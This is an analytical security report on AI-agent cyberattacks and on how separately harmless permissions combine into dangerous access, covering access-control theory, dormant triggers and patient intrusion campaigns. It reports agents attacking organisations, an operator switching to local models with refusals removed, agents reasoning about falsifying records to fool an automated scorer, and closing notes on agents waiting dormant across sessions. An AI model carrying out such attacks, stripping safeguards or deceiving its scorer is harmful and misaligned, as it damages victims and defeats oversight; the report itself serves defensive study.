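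In October, TrendAI, the enterprise division of the security vendor Trend Micro, described three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. On one server, a free penetration-testing tool called CyberStrikeAI had divided work ranging from reconnaissance to data theft and report writing among 44 agents. In a short period that month, the system tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. Not all of these tests necessarily led to a break-in.

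The other two servers belonged to human-led operations. In one, the attackers used a language model to speed up planning and tool writing over 24 days, and stole land records, Windows credentials and email data. Of the three operations, this one had the best-documented theft, although another used a team of 44 agents. In the remaining operation, the attackers used AI only to help build tools for at least six campaigns between January and October. TrendAI's researchers said the attackers' work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although AI allows them to try thousands at once.

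Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on November 4, describes a smaller team of 12 agents. Acronis, which also sells security products, traced the team to one operator in Taiwan. Some agents built and maintained the system while others scanned for weaknesses and attacked. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches and theft of medical and personal data at universities and emergency-service providers.

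BOSSAI is also the best evidence of how such teams fail. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator fell back on less capable models, run locally with their refusals removed. These agents made frequent mistakes and produced more data than one person could handle. The operator had told them to work independently, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their scope. One person can evidently direct attacks on hundreds of organisations this way, but with poor control over the agents.

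A stronger claim about autonomy followed two weeks later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's threat investigators had found an attack run by a system they called exploit_agent. The Hugging Face intrusion also ran without human direction, but nobody had ordered it, so Google's case may be the first fully automated attack that people intended. Google also has a commercial interest in the claim, since *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026) promotes the company's AI defence product alongside the findings.

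Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on machine-speed intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent systems designed for penetration testing. Attackers who use these ready-made systems don't have to design their own orchestrator. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also found attackers using standard tools. Their *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* tracks several campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across different platforms.

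India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, reported a stealthier kind of attack in November. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes attackers who changed business records or approval relationships so that trusted systems made the payments through the normal process, without raising an alert. In separate searches for intruders, CERT-In also found clusters of agents doing reconnaissance and other intrusion tasks in parallel at companies, government bodies and universities. It describes the payment frauds only as AI-assisted, and has not said that such clusters carried them out or how much money was lost.

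### The cases against the definition

In the table, "unclear" means that the published evidence does not settle the point.

| Case | Agents | Shared work | Staged | Waits for assembled access | Parts look ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | Several groups | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | To the model |
| Hugging Face | About 700 | Yes | Yes | No | Some early messages only |
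| Six-hour credential theft | Several | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Outgoing traffic |
| CyberStrikeAI | 44 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear |
| BOSSAI | 12 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Google's automated attack | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it | No |
| Unit 42's campaigns | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No sign of it | Tools only |
| Payment fraud in India | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

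Five cases clearly meet the first two conditions, as honest teams of agents often do. Almost every case lacks the third. The espionage campaign paused before harmful steps, but to get a person's approval, not to wait for a missing permission. Its software nevertheless had much of what such waiting would require. It stored the state of each attack for days, and Claude had mapped which stolen credentials opened which systems. An operator could probably have used the same design to wait until a particular set of credentials was complete. The observed attackers had little reason to wait, because they could profit from each database or password separately.

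Payment fraud gives attackers a better reason to prepare before they take anything, because a false payment goes through only if both the altered record and the necessary approval are in place. The Indian cases are therefore the closest match to the third and fourth conditions, although the published evidence doesn't establish that several agents shared the work. The Hugging Face case has the best evidence of shared work, but the agents attacked openly as soon as they could.

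Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the observer and, in these cases, also on the log and period examined. In the espionage campaign, the tasks looked ordinary to Claude, but their combined rate looked unusual to Anthropic. At OpenAI, the first message board needed only the credentials that agents already had for installing software. At Hugging Face, the same population of agents uploaded malicious files and took control of servers.

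### Speed, stealth and the missing cases

Agents have generally revealed themselves by how fast, how often and how persistently they act. According to Otto, Google's investigators found that the tools behind the automated attack sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces even when they succeed. The espionage campaign ran at a pace no human team could match. The agents in the Hugging Face case produced thousands of events over a weekend and lost their access about two days after they first ran commands there. Dekel and Fakterman also describe distinct traces in the campaigns they tracked.

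Elastic, which sells detection software, goes further and says that its existing rules cover the types of behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion. That is plausible, because running code, collecting credentials and moving between clusters are familiar stages of an attack. But it is much easier to match rules to a known attack afterwards than to catch one as it happens. A fair test would also count how often the same rules raise an alarm on a normal weekend. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, as OpenAI's experience on June 27 shows.

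Two cases fit the finding less well. The six-hour theft was fast, but its outgoing traffic looked legitimate. The Indian payments raised no alert, and CERT-In says in another advisory that agent tools cut the time from first access to final impact in a financially motivated campaign from days to a few hours. Speed and stealth may conflict mainly when agents have to search, because trying thousands of possible ways in is much easier to notice than changing one business record and sending one payment through the usual approvals.

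Some of the noise may also be a choice. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, expects criminals to favour attacks that are faster than defenders can respond to, according to The Hacker News. If a theft takes six hours and the security team needs a day to respond, the thief loses little by being conspicuous, though that would change if defenders became faster. The Hugging Face agents were careless about human observers for a different reason. METR found that when they reasoned about falsifying their records, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer and never people, so their noise is poor evidence of how agents would behave if they were trying to hide from a security team.

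A more serious objection is that the record contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Let *q* be the share of all agent attacks that are quiet, and let *d*<sub>q</sub> and *d*<sub>n</sub> be the chances that investigators discover a quiet attack and a noisy one. The quiet share among known cases is then

$$\frac{q\,d_q}{q\,d_q + (1-q)\,d_n}$$

If half of all attacks were quiet, and investigators discovered 5% of the quiet ones and 60% of the noisy ones, quiet attacks would make up only about 8% of known cases. A sample of seven independent known cases would then have a 57% chance of including no quiet attacks. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how little a handful of noisy cases can establish about the attacks nobody has found. The speed-for-stealth finding describes the known attacks reasonably well, but it doesn't establish that agents can't work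 quietly.

Quiet attacks by agents can also go unrecorded as agent attacks after someone discovers them, because investigators often infer that agents took part from the pace and pattern of the activity. If a team of agents logged in with valid passwords and worked at a human pace, an investigator might reasonably blame a person. Investigators do find long, well-hidden intrusions as well as noisy attacks. SecurityBrief's *Google Mandiant report spots faster, stealthier cyberattacks* (2026) describes both rapid early stages and persistent intrusions in a review based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. Human intruders can account for the long intrusions, so they are not proof of hidden agents.

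Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign through its own records of Claude's use, without relying on a victim to raise an alarm. TrendAI studied CyberStrikeAI through an exposed attack server, and Acronis could examine BOSSAI's whole infrastructure. Sources like these can reveal some attacks that victims missed, and so far they too have revealed broad, hurried campaigns more often than patient ones.

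But an operator who leaves a server exposed is probably careless in other ways, and a provider can see only how its own models are used. BOSSAI's operator ran models locally after the commercial ones refused. The Hacker News also reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of breaking into cloud systems and running an open-weight model there, where AI companies couldn't see it. If such a group also secures its own servers, the only evidence left is in the victims' logs, where quiet attacks are hardest to find.

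## How separately harmless permissions add up to dangerous access

A quiet attack may leave little in the victim's logs, but the permissions it depends on exist before the harmful step, so a company can examine them in advance. Checking one account at a time, which is the natural approach, can miss dangerous combinations of permissions, because the system looks safe if no single account can do serious harm.

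Suppose that erasing a company's backups requires an administrator's account on the backup system, a network path to the vault that holds the copies, and a second person's approval. An intruder uses three agents to get them. The first obtains the account. The second gains control of a monitoring machine that can connect to the vault. The third gets a colleague to approve what looks like a routine request to delete old copies. Each permission has a legitimate use, and none of the agents can erase anything alone.

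The reasoning behind the account-by-account review runs as follows:

1. Each agent lacks at least one of the three things it needs.
2. No agent will later obtain all three.
3. A group of agents can do only what at least one of its members can do alone.
4. Therefore no group of these agents can erase the backups.

The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. Premise 1 is true here and easy to check. Premise 2 depends on how permissions spread. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1970s, and it can be surprisingly hard to predict. Premise 3 is false because the first agent can log in through the second agent's machine and use the approval that the third obtained.

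### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a user or program and each column for something to protect. The cells list the rights that the one has over the other. For the backup example, the matrix is nearly empty:

| | Backup system | Vault network | Deletion request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Administer | | |
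| Agent 2 | | Connect | |
| Agent 3 | | | Submit with approval |

Lampson also gave rules for changing the table. The owner of a file can give others access to it, for example, and a program can pass on a right that carries a "copy flag". An administrator must therefore consider every table that these rules could produce from the current one.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) states this problem precisely. In its model, subjects (users and programs) change the matrix through commands. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it just before. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

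Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof makes the matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape according to fixed rules:

1. Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
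3. The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, and only the subject at the machine's current position has it.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for the expected state and symbol, replaces both, and moves the state to a neighbouring subject. If the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether this will happen. An algorithm that decided safety for every matrix could make that prediction, so it cannot exist.

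Despite this result, an administrator may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) reports that a textbook by the computer scientist Matt Bishop calls the construction deliberately artificial and its assumptions impractical for real systems.

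Real systems also limit how many accounts they can contain, so the question is decidable in principle, but it can still be very hard to answer. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when no commands create subjects or objects. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method is fast on all such problems.

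It is easier to prove that a system is unsafe than that it is safe, because a single sequence of commands that ends in a leak is enough proof. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes a program that searches for such sequences. Any leak it finds is real, but the system may still be unsafe if it finds none.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns the main result. They also pointed out that defenders may want to know whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right over a particular object, not just whether the right can leak somewhere. They proved that the more specific question is undecidable too.

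### Passing rights along

The general model is hard to analyse partly because its designer can choose almost any commands, whereas the take-grant model has only four. It represents permissions as a graph, with arrows from each subject to the things it has rights over. A subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has. A subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new subjects or objects and drop rights they hold.

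Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that even such simple rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". But whether one subject can ever acquire a given right depends only on certain paths in the graph. A program can test for these paths in linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long to check.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, which became a journal article in 1981, worked out how many subjects have to cooperate. Snyder counts as a conspirator any subject that must apply at least one of the rules. Suppose an agent wants the right to administer the backup system, and another account, the keeper, already has it:

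| Arrangement | Fewest conspirators | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can take from the keeper | 1 | Agent |
| The keeper can grant to a folder, and the agent can take from it | 2 | Agent and keeper |
| The agent and the keeper can each only take from a third account | 3 | All three |
| The agent and the keeper can each only take from a folder | Impossible | |

In the first arrangement, the keeper does nothing and may never notice. In the third arrangement, neither side can pass anything to the other until the third account creates something both can use. A folder cannot do this because it cannot act on its own.

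For larger systems, Snyder draws a second graph, the conspiracy graph. Each subject's access set contains the subject itself and everything it can take from or grant to, directly or through a chain of take rights. Two subjects are neighbours if their sets overlap at a point where one can leave a right and the other can pick it up, or if the overlap includes one of the two subjects. The minimum number of conspirators is the number of subjects on the shortest path between the receiving end and the holding end. With *n* subjects, building this graph takes about *n*² operations, and finding the path takes linear time.

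A security team can use a low count to identify the rights that are easiest to steal. A high count does not mean a right is safe, because an intruder who controls three accounts can supply three conspirators. Some conspirators may not know they are helping. Snyder's definition of theft excludes cases where the owner grants away the stolen right, but it allows the owner to help in other ways, since someone could trick the owner into doing so. The colleague who approves a deletion without knowing its purpose is in a similar position. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) later applied the same kind of count to the flow of information and used it to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

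### Using rights for one another

A company could use the take-grant model to check premise 2, that no single agent will obtain all three things, by running one test for each right. But even if the premise holds, the agents may not need to pass on any rights, because each can use its own rights on the others' behalf.

Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguished *de jure* from *de facto* transfers. In a *de jure* transfer, a user acquires the authority to read some information. In a *de facto* transfer, the user gets the information, usually as a copy and with other people's help, but may be unable to get the authority to read it. Lampson had noticed a related gap in 1971. Under the usual rules, a program cannot stop a subordinate from cooperating with an independent third party, for instance to cheat on a test.

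The backup example works the same way. The first agent never gets its own right to connect to the vault, and the second never learns the administrator's password. The attack doesn't change the access matrix, so an auditor who checks whether any agent could acquire all three rights might correctly conclude that none could, even an hour before the backups disappear.

A safety test can also miss leaks if it leaves out trusted people. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it, since these subjects will not leak rights themselves. Li and Tripunitara (2005) object in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that others can still use a trusted subject as an intermediary, so they keep trusted subjects in the model and only forbid them to make changes.

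### Attack graphs

Attack graphs show what an intruder can do by combining permissions, weaknesses and network connections. In early versions, each node described the state of the whole network, so the number of nodes could grow exponentially. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports that one tool for building such graphs took about 15 minutes on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each, and produced a graph with ten million edges.

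Ou and colleagues gave each node a single fact instead, such as "the intruder can run programs on the file server". A fact can have several possible causes, and any one of them is enough, so it works as an "or" node. Each cause can have several conditions, and all of them must hold, so it works as an "and" node. The backup example looks like this:

- The intruders can erase the backups. This requires **all** of the following:
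  - Control of an administrator's account, through **either** a stolen password **or** a role that another administrator assigned.
  - A network path to the vault, through **either** the monitoring machine **or** a backup server.
  - A second person's approval, through **either** a deceived colleague **or** control of an approver's account.

There are eight ways to complete this attack, since each of the three requirements has two alternatives. The graph represents all eight with one "and" node, the six alternatives and the facts that link them, and this compactness is why the method scales. Ou and colleagues proved that the graph's size is polynomial in the size of the network, and generated graphs for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time. *ATAG* (2025) extends the same tool, MulVAL, with new rules for applications built from AI agents.

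The method assumes that an intruder's privileges only ever increase. Ou and colleagues argue that this simplification rarely matters because almost every attack stems from a configuration that an administrator can examine. The assumption fits the account and the network path well, but the approval less well, since a colleague can withdraw it or it may expire. Whether the agents ever hold all three at once therefore depends on how long the access they gather lasts.

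### Why safety does not compose

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the flaw in premise 3 as a theorem about AI agents. Each agent starts with a set of capabilities *A*, and each rule has a set of conditions *S* and a set of results *T*. The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), contains everything the agent can eventually reach. To compute it, start with *A*, add the results of every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeat until nothing changes:

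$$C_0 = A, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \bigcup_{S \subseteq C_i} T$$

A set of capabilities *A* is safe if its closure contains nothing from the set *F* of forbidden capabilities, i.e. cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅. Spera proves that two sets *A* and *B* can both be safe while their union *A* ∪ *B* is not. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, which is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce the forbidden *f*. The sets {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are then each safe, but their union {*u*₁, *u*₂} is not.

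In the backup example, the only rule is

$$\{\text{account}, \text{path}, \text{approval}\} \rightarrow \{\text{erase}\}$$

and *F* contains only "erase". No rule applies to an agent with one of the three things, so its closure is just what it started with. The same is true of any pair. The three agents form seven possible groups, counting single agents, and six are safe. Only the full team is unsafe, so a company that carefully tested every agent and every pair would find nothing wrong.

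Assembled access can now have a formal definition. A group *G* has assembled access to an act *f* if

$$f \in \mathrm{cl}\Big(\bigcup_{i \in G} A_i\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad f \notin \mathrm{cl}(A_i) \text{ for every } i \in G$$

The theorem shows that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, not that they always do. They can do so only if at least one rule has two or more conditions. If every act needed only one permission, the closure of a union would be the union of the closures, and premise 3 would be true. The model also assumes that agents keep every capability they gain, that they pool everything, and that the list of rules is complete. The first two assumptions can make a system look more dangerous than it is, while an incomplete list can make it look safer.

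Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. For example, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) examines whether connecting computer systems that have each passed a security review could let an opponent pass data improperly between them without defeating any system secure enough to be trusted with that flow.

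Rules with several conditions seem to be common in agents' work. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. The figure doesn't measure how often such combinations are dangerous, because these were ordinary tasks and an automatic rule identified many of the dependencies.

### The number of groups

Since checking single agents and pairs isn't enough, a security team might try to check every group. The number of groups of *k* agents among *n* is

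$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

| Agents | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 8.25 trillion |

A computer that takes a thousandth of a second to check each group would need about 46 hours to check every group of three among 1,000 agents, and about 260 years to check every group of five. The roughly 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack could form about 57 million groups of three.

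A team that knows the rules can avoid most of this work. Any subset of a safe set is also safe in Spera's model, so if all the agents together cannot reach a forbidden act, one calculation is enough to show that every group is safe. Backups are harder, because some combination of people must be able to erase them when the company wants to. The team then has to find which small groups can do it. Spera does this with minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations that become safe if any one element is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include at least one of these sets. The simple example has only one such set, {account, path, approval}. Four closure calculations, one for the full set and one with each element left out, confirm that it is minimal.

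Suppose 100 agents work at the company. Ten have a suitable account, five others have a path to the vault and 20 others can obtain approval. They form 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 dangerous groups of three, which the team can find from three lists of names without testing all 161,700 possible groups of three. Closing the five network paths would break all the dangerous groups. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest set of security measures that blocks all attacks is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, in which the task is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from every dangerous combination. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but the paper gives a fast approximate method with a guaranteed limit on how much larger its answer can be than the smallest set.

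The large numbers matter most when nobody knows the rules and the team has to watch what groups of agents do. If each trial took ten minutes, testing every group of three among 100 agents one after another would take about three years. Testing a larger group saves time only if it turns out to be safe, because every smaller group within it is then safe too.

### Permission systems that are easy to check

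Li and Tripunitara offer the main reply to the undecidability result. Many systems use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file or other object decides who may use it. Other researchers had claimed that safety is undecidable in these systems, a claim Li and Tripunitara call a "myth". The 1976 model can also express systems very different from these, so a result about the general model need not apply to discretionary access control. Li and Tripunitara gave an efficient algorithm for deciding safety in the Graham-Denning scheme, an early discretionary design, and summarised another for the Griffiths-Wade scheme, the basis of access control in most relational databases.

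| Permission system | Difficulty of deciding safety |
|---|---|
| General access matrix | Undecidable |
| General matrix, nothing new created | PSPACE-complete |
| General matrix, one operation per command | NP-complete |
| Griffiths-Wade | Time grows with the fourth power of the input |
| Graham-Denning | Time grows with the cube of the input |
| Take-grant | Linear time |

Doubling the input multiplies the running time of a cubic algorithm by eight and that of a fourth-power algorithm by 16, which is manageable for many systems. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems have running times that grow much faster in the worst case. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) also stresses that the difficulty depends heavily on the exact version of the question.

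The reply refutes the claim that nobody can check permissions, and it gives designers a good reason to prefer simple permission systems. But it doesn't justify reviewing each account separately. The take-grant test is fast because it follows paths through the graph of the whole system, and the closure calculation finds the danger to the backups only when it starts from all three agents' permissions. Both methods check the agents together instead of wrongly inferring that they are safe as a group because each is safe alone.

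These algorithms also check different things. Those for Graham-Denning and Griffiths-Wade determine whether a subject can obtain a right, so they can return "safe" for each of the three agents while the group erases the backups. To catch the group, someone has to write a rule stating that an account, a path and an approval together allow erasure. Ou and colleagues' tool gets much of its information from programs that scan machines and networks, but such programs are unlikely to find a requirement for a colleague's approval, which a company may record only in a policy document. This requirement is a form of separation of duty, which divides a dangerous act among several people. If the analyst leaves the approval out of the rule, the tool warns about the account and path even without the approval, and if the whole rule is missing, it finds no danger.

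## Attacks that wait until every part is in place

A complete list of rules would show a company which agents could work together to erase its backups, but not when they might do it. The agents may wait for months, and what a defender can find in that time depends on what they are waiting for.

A trigger condition can be written as a test, *T*, that is true or false of the situation *s(t)* at time *t*, including the clock, the network and any messages from the attacker. The harmful step comes at the first moment when the test is true:

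$$t^{*} = \min\{t : T(s(t)) \text{ is true}\}$$

| Kind of wait | The condition becomes true when | Example | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A date arrives or a delay runs out | A program stays idle for two weeks | Run it with the clock moved forward |
| Logic bomb | Some fact about the machine or its data changes | A payroll program deletes files once its author's name leaves the staff list | Find the test in the code, or recreate the fact |
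| Outside command | A message arrives from the attacker | A backdoor contacts a server and asks for orders | Watch or block the channel |
| Assembled access | The agents' pooled permissions allow the act | Agents gather an account, a network path and an approval | Remove one of the permissions |

An analyst can set off a timer in a laboratory that contains nothing from the target, whereas a logic bomb may need a detail that exists only there, although many writers count timers as simple logic bombs. An attack that waits for the agents to assemble enough access differs from both, because the company controls whether the condition can come true. In the notation of the previous section, the condition is true once *f* ∈ cl(⋃ *A*ᵢ(*t*)), where *A*ᵢ(*t*) is what agent *i* holds at time *t*. An administrator who removes a necessary permission makes it false again, even if they haven't noticed the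 agents.

### Why inspecting the parts can fail

A defender who finds a dormant program would naturally take it apart to see what it is for. Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, showed how a program can keep its purpose secret even from someone who reads every line. Their "agents" were small programs that travel between computers, and one of their examples is a harmless patent search. Alice has invented a smoke detector with a snooze alarm and wants to know whether anyone has patented it, without revealing the idea to the owner of the database:

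1. Alice applies a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, to the phrase "smoke detector with snooze alarm". The result is a key.
2. She uses the key to encrypt an instruction to report back to her.
3. She gives the program the encrypted instruction and a separate fingerprint of the phrase, but neither the phrase nor the key.
4. The program takes the fingerprint of every five-word phrase in the database. If one matches, the program can calculate the key from that phrase and decrypt the instruction.

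The database's owner can learn Alice's idea from the program only if the idea is already in the database. Riordan and Schneier point out that a virus could use the same method to carry instructions readable only inside one company's network.

They also describe a threshold version that uses secret sharing, which splits a key into *n* pieces so that any *m* of them can rebuild it. Each piece is tied to a different observation, so the program could read its instructions only when, say, at least three of five facts held. This is close to waiting until the needed access has been assembled, although the program only detects that the facts hold and gains no permissions from them.

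The paper gives constructions and informal arguments, not formal proofs. Its main assumption is that the analyst neither has nor can guess the activating environment. A secret date is easy to guess, since ten years contain only about 3,650 days. The time-based versions therefore rely on an outside server that releases a new secret as each date arrives, and that server could help the analyst.

Combinations are much harder to guess. Suppose a program looks for three particular machine names. A network of 1,000 machines has about 166 million such triples, and a computer that tests a billion a second could test them all in under a second. An outsider who must consider a billion names worldwide would need more than five billion years on the same computer.

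The intended victim is better placed than that outsider because it owns the activating environment. Riordan and Schneier accept that anyone with both the program and its environment can obtain all the program's secrets. The victim still has to notice the program first, but the encrypted block and the repeated searching may reveal it. Riordan and Schneier also suggest that defenders use the method to encrypt parts of an intrusion detector, so that an intruder who obtains a copy can't read what sets it off.

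An attacker can also hide a program's purpose by dividing it up. Eric Filiol, who studies computer viruses, formalised this idea in 2007 as k-ary code. Gueguen (2010), in *Van Wijngaarden grammars, metamorphism and K-ary malwares*, restates the definition: a k-ary virus is a family of *k* files that together do what an ordinary virus does. Some of the files may not even be programs, and each can behave harmlessly alone. They may act one after another or all at once. How much a defender gains by finding one file depends on how the files refer to each other:

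| References between the files | Effect of finding one file |
|---|---|
| Each refers to the others | It leads to all of them |
| None refers to another | The others are unaffected, and the attacker can replace the lost file |
| References run in one direction | Files earlier in the sequence are unaffected |

Teams of agents vary in much the same way, depending on whether each agent knows only its own task or can also find a workspace they all share.

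*Testing Detection of K-Ary Code Obfuscated by Metamorphic and Polymorphic Techniques* (Harter and Rowe, 2021) credits Filiol with a proof that detecting the malicious features of k-ary code is NP-complete. The proof concerns the worst case, so not every divided program is necessarily hard to find. *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (Jacob, Filiol and Debar, 2009) shows that no algorithm can detect all malware in a broader model, where programs exchange messages with each other and with their surroundings. Detection becomes decidable in that model under certain restrictions on the programs. The two results need not conflict, because the model that Jacob and colleagues cite for k-ary code is much narrower and describes how the parts depend on one another with Boolean functions, which work only with true and false.

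Harter and Rowe also tested whether a detector could match the parts. In each of 1,000 runs, they cut a real piece of malware into five parts and mixed them with 200 harmless programs. There are about 2.9 billion ways to choose five files from 205, so they grouped files with similar byte patterns instead of trying every combination. They repeated the experiment with 15 parts and reported moderate success overall. The method depends on the parts having similar byte patterns, which is plausible when one author wrote them all with the same tools. Harter and Rowe knew of few k-ary programs outside laboratories, so nobody knows how well the method would work against real attackers.

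Both lines of research concern hidden code, but agents that log in with valid passwords and use a system's existing tools may leave no suspicious file to decrypt or match.

### Three patient campaigns

Three well-documented campaigns show what patient human intruders have waited for.

The intruders at SolarWinds, which sells the network-monitoring software Orion, used three kinds of trigger in turn. They first got in on September 4, 2019, and inserted test code eight days later, the company's chief executive told CRN, a trade publication. SolarWinds describes a test run that October. In February 2020, the intruders began to insert the real backdoor with a program called Sunspot. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that Sunspot waited until developers opened particular Orion source files, which makes it a logic bomb in the sense used here. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent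 it to customers as a routine update.

The backdoor stayed dormant on a customer's machine for 12 to 14 days, then contacted the attackers' server for commands (FireEye, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, 2020). A customer who tested the update for a week would have seen nothing unusual. Once inside, the attackers always moved around the network with different credentials from those they had used to enter it, so no single account's record showed both the entry and the later movement.

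SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on December 12, 2020, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). The intruders had first got in 15 months earlier. FireEye, a security company, had found the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, later said the investigation began when staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account.

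Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, seems to have been waiting for a political event. CISA said in a joint announcement (TSA, 2024) that its evidence strongly suggested China was preparing destructive attacks for use in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years and studied them throughout, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*.

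US agencies discovered this while responding to incidents. TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years* explains that the group's activity did not fit ordinary espionage. The agencies judged with high confidence that the intruders were preparing to move from office networks into the systems that control physical equipment. Nobody saw the trigger, so the agencies inferred it from where the intruders went and what they left alone. Such a trigger need not appear in the victim's network, because people in another country can decide when to attack.

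The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, first gained the project's trust. An account named Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless patch in October 2021. In 2022, other accounts complained that the sole maintainer was too slow and should bring in help. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer and released a version with the hidden backdoor in February 2024. Each patch and complaint looked normal for an open-source project. Nobody has established who was behind the accounts, but if they were coordinated, they were a coalition as this report defines it.

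The XZ backdoor then waited for an outside command, which had to carry a digital signature that only the attacker could make. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed it on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the release. He had noticed that remote logins took half a second longer than usual and used too much processing power. By that date the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most organisations run.

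SolarWinds and XZ Utils were both discovered because someone noticed a small side effect that they could easily have ignored, not because anyone read the dormant code and recognised its purpose.

### How long intruders stay

Most known intrusions are much shorter. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives the newest figures from Mandiant's investigations:

| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
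|---|---|
| All | Median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before |
| Espionage | Median of 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers hired under false identities | Median of 122 days |
| Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Up to nearly 400 days |

Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in the overall median dwell time to intruders who stay for long periods, often on network-edge devices that send little data to security tools. Meanwhile, many criminals have become faster. One group often breaks in and hands its access to another, and Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The overall median thus combines both kinds of intruder. It also covers only discovered intrusions, and an extortionist deliberately ends the dwell time by sending a ransom demand.

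Long stays make a staged attack harder to reconstruct. Kutscher notes that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, which is less than a quarter of the longest BRICKSTORM stays. If agents gathered three permissions over a year, the record of the first could be gone before they obtained the last. An investigator would then see the final act and an account with access they couldn't explain.

These figures provide little information about agents. Kutscher writes that Mandiant attributes the vast majority of breaches to human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

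### When an agent judges the moment

Fixed code can respond only to a trigger that its author foresaw. An AI agent could start with a general goal, examine what it has and decide whether that is enough. To wait across many short sessions, the agent would need a memory that outlasts each one, but this can be as simple as the progress notes that Carlini's compiler agents kept.

The agent also doesn't need to run while it waits. A scheduled task can start it, or a mailbox rule can start it when an email arrives, as with ordinary AI office assistants. A scan of running programs between those events would not find it. Because something must start the agent, defenders can list these tasks and rules, although many will belong to legitimate agents.

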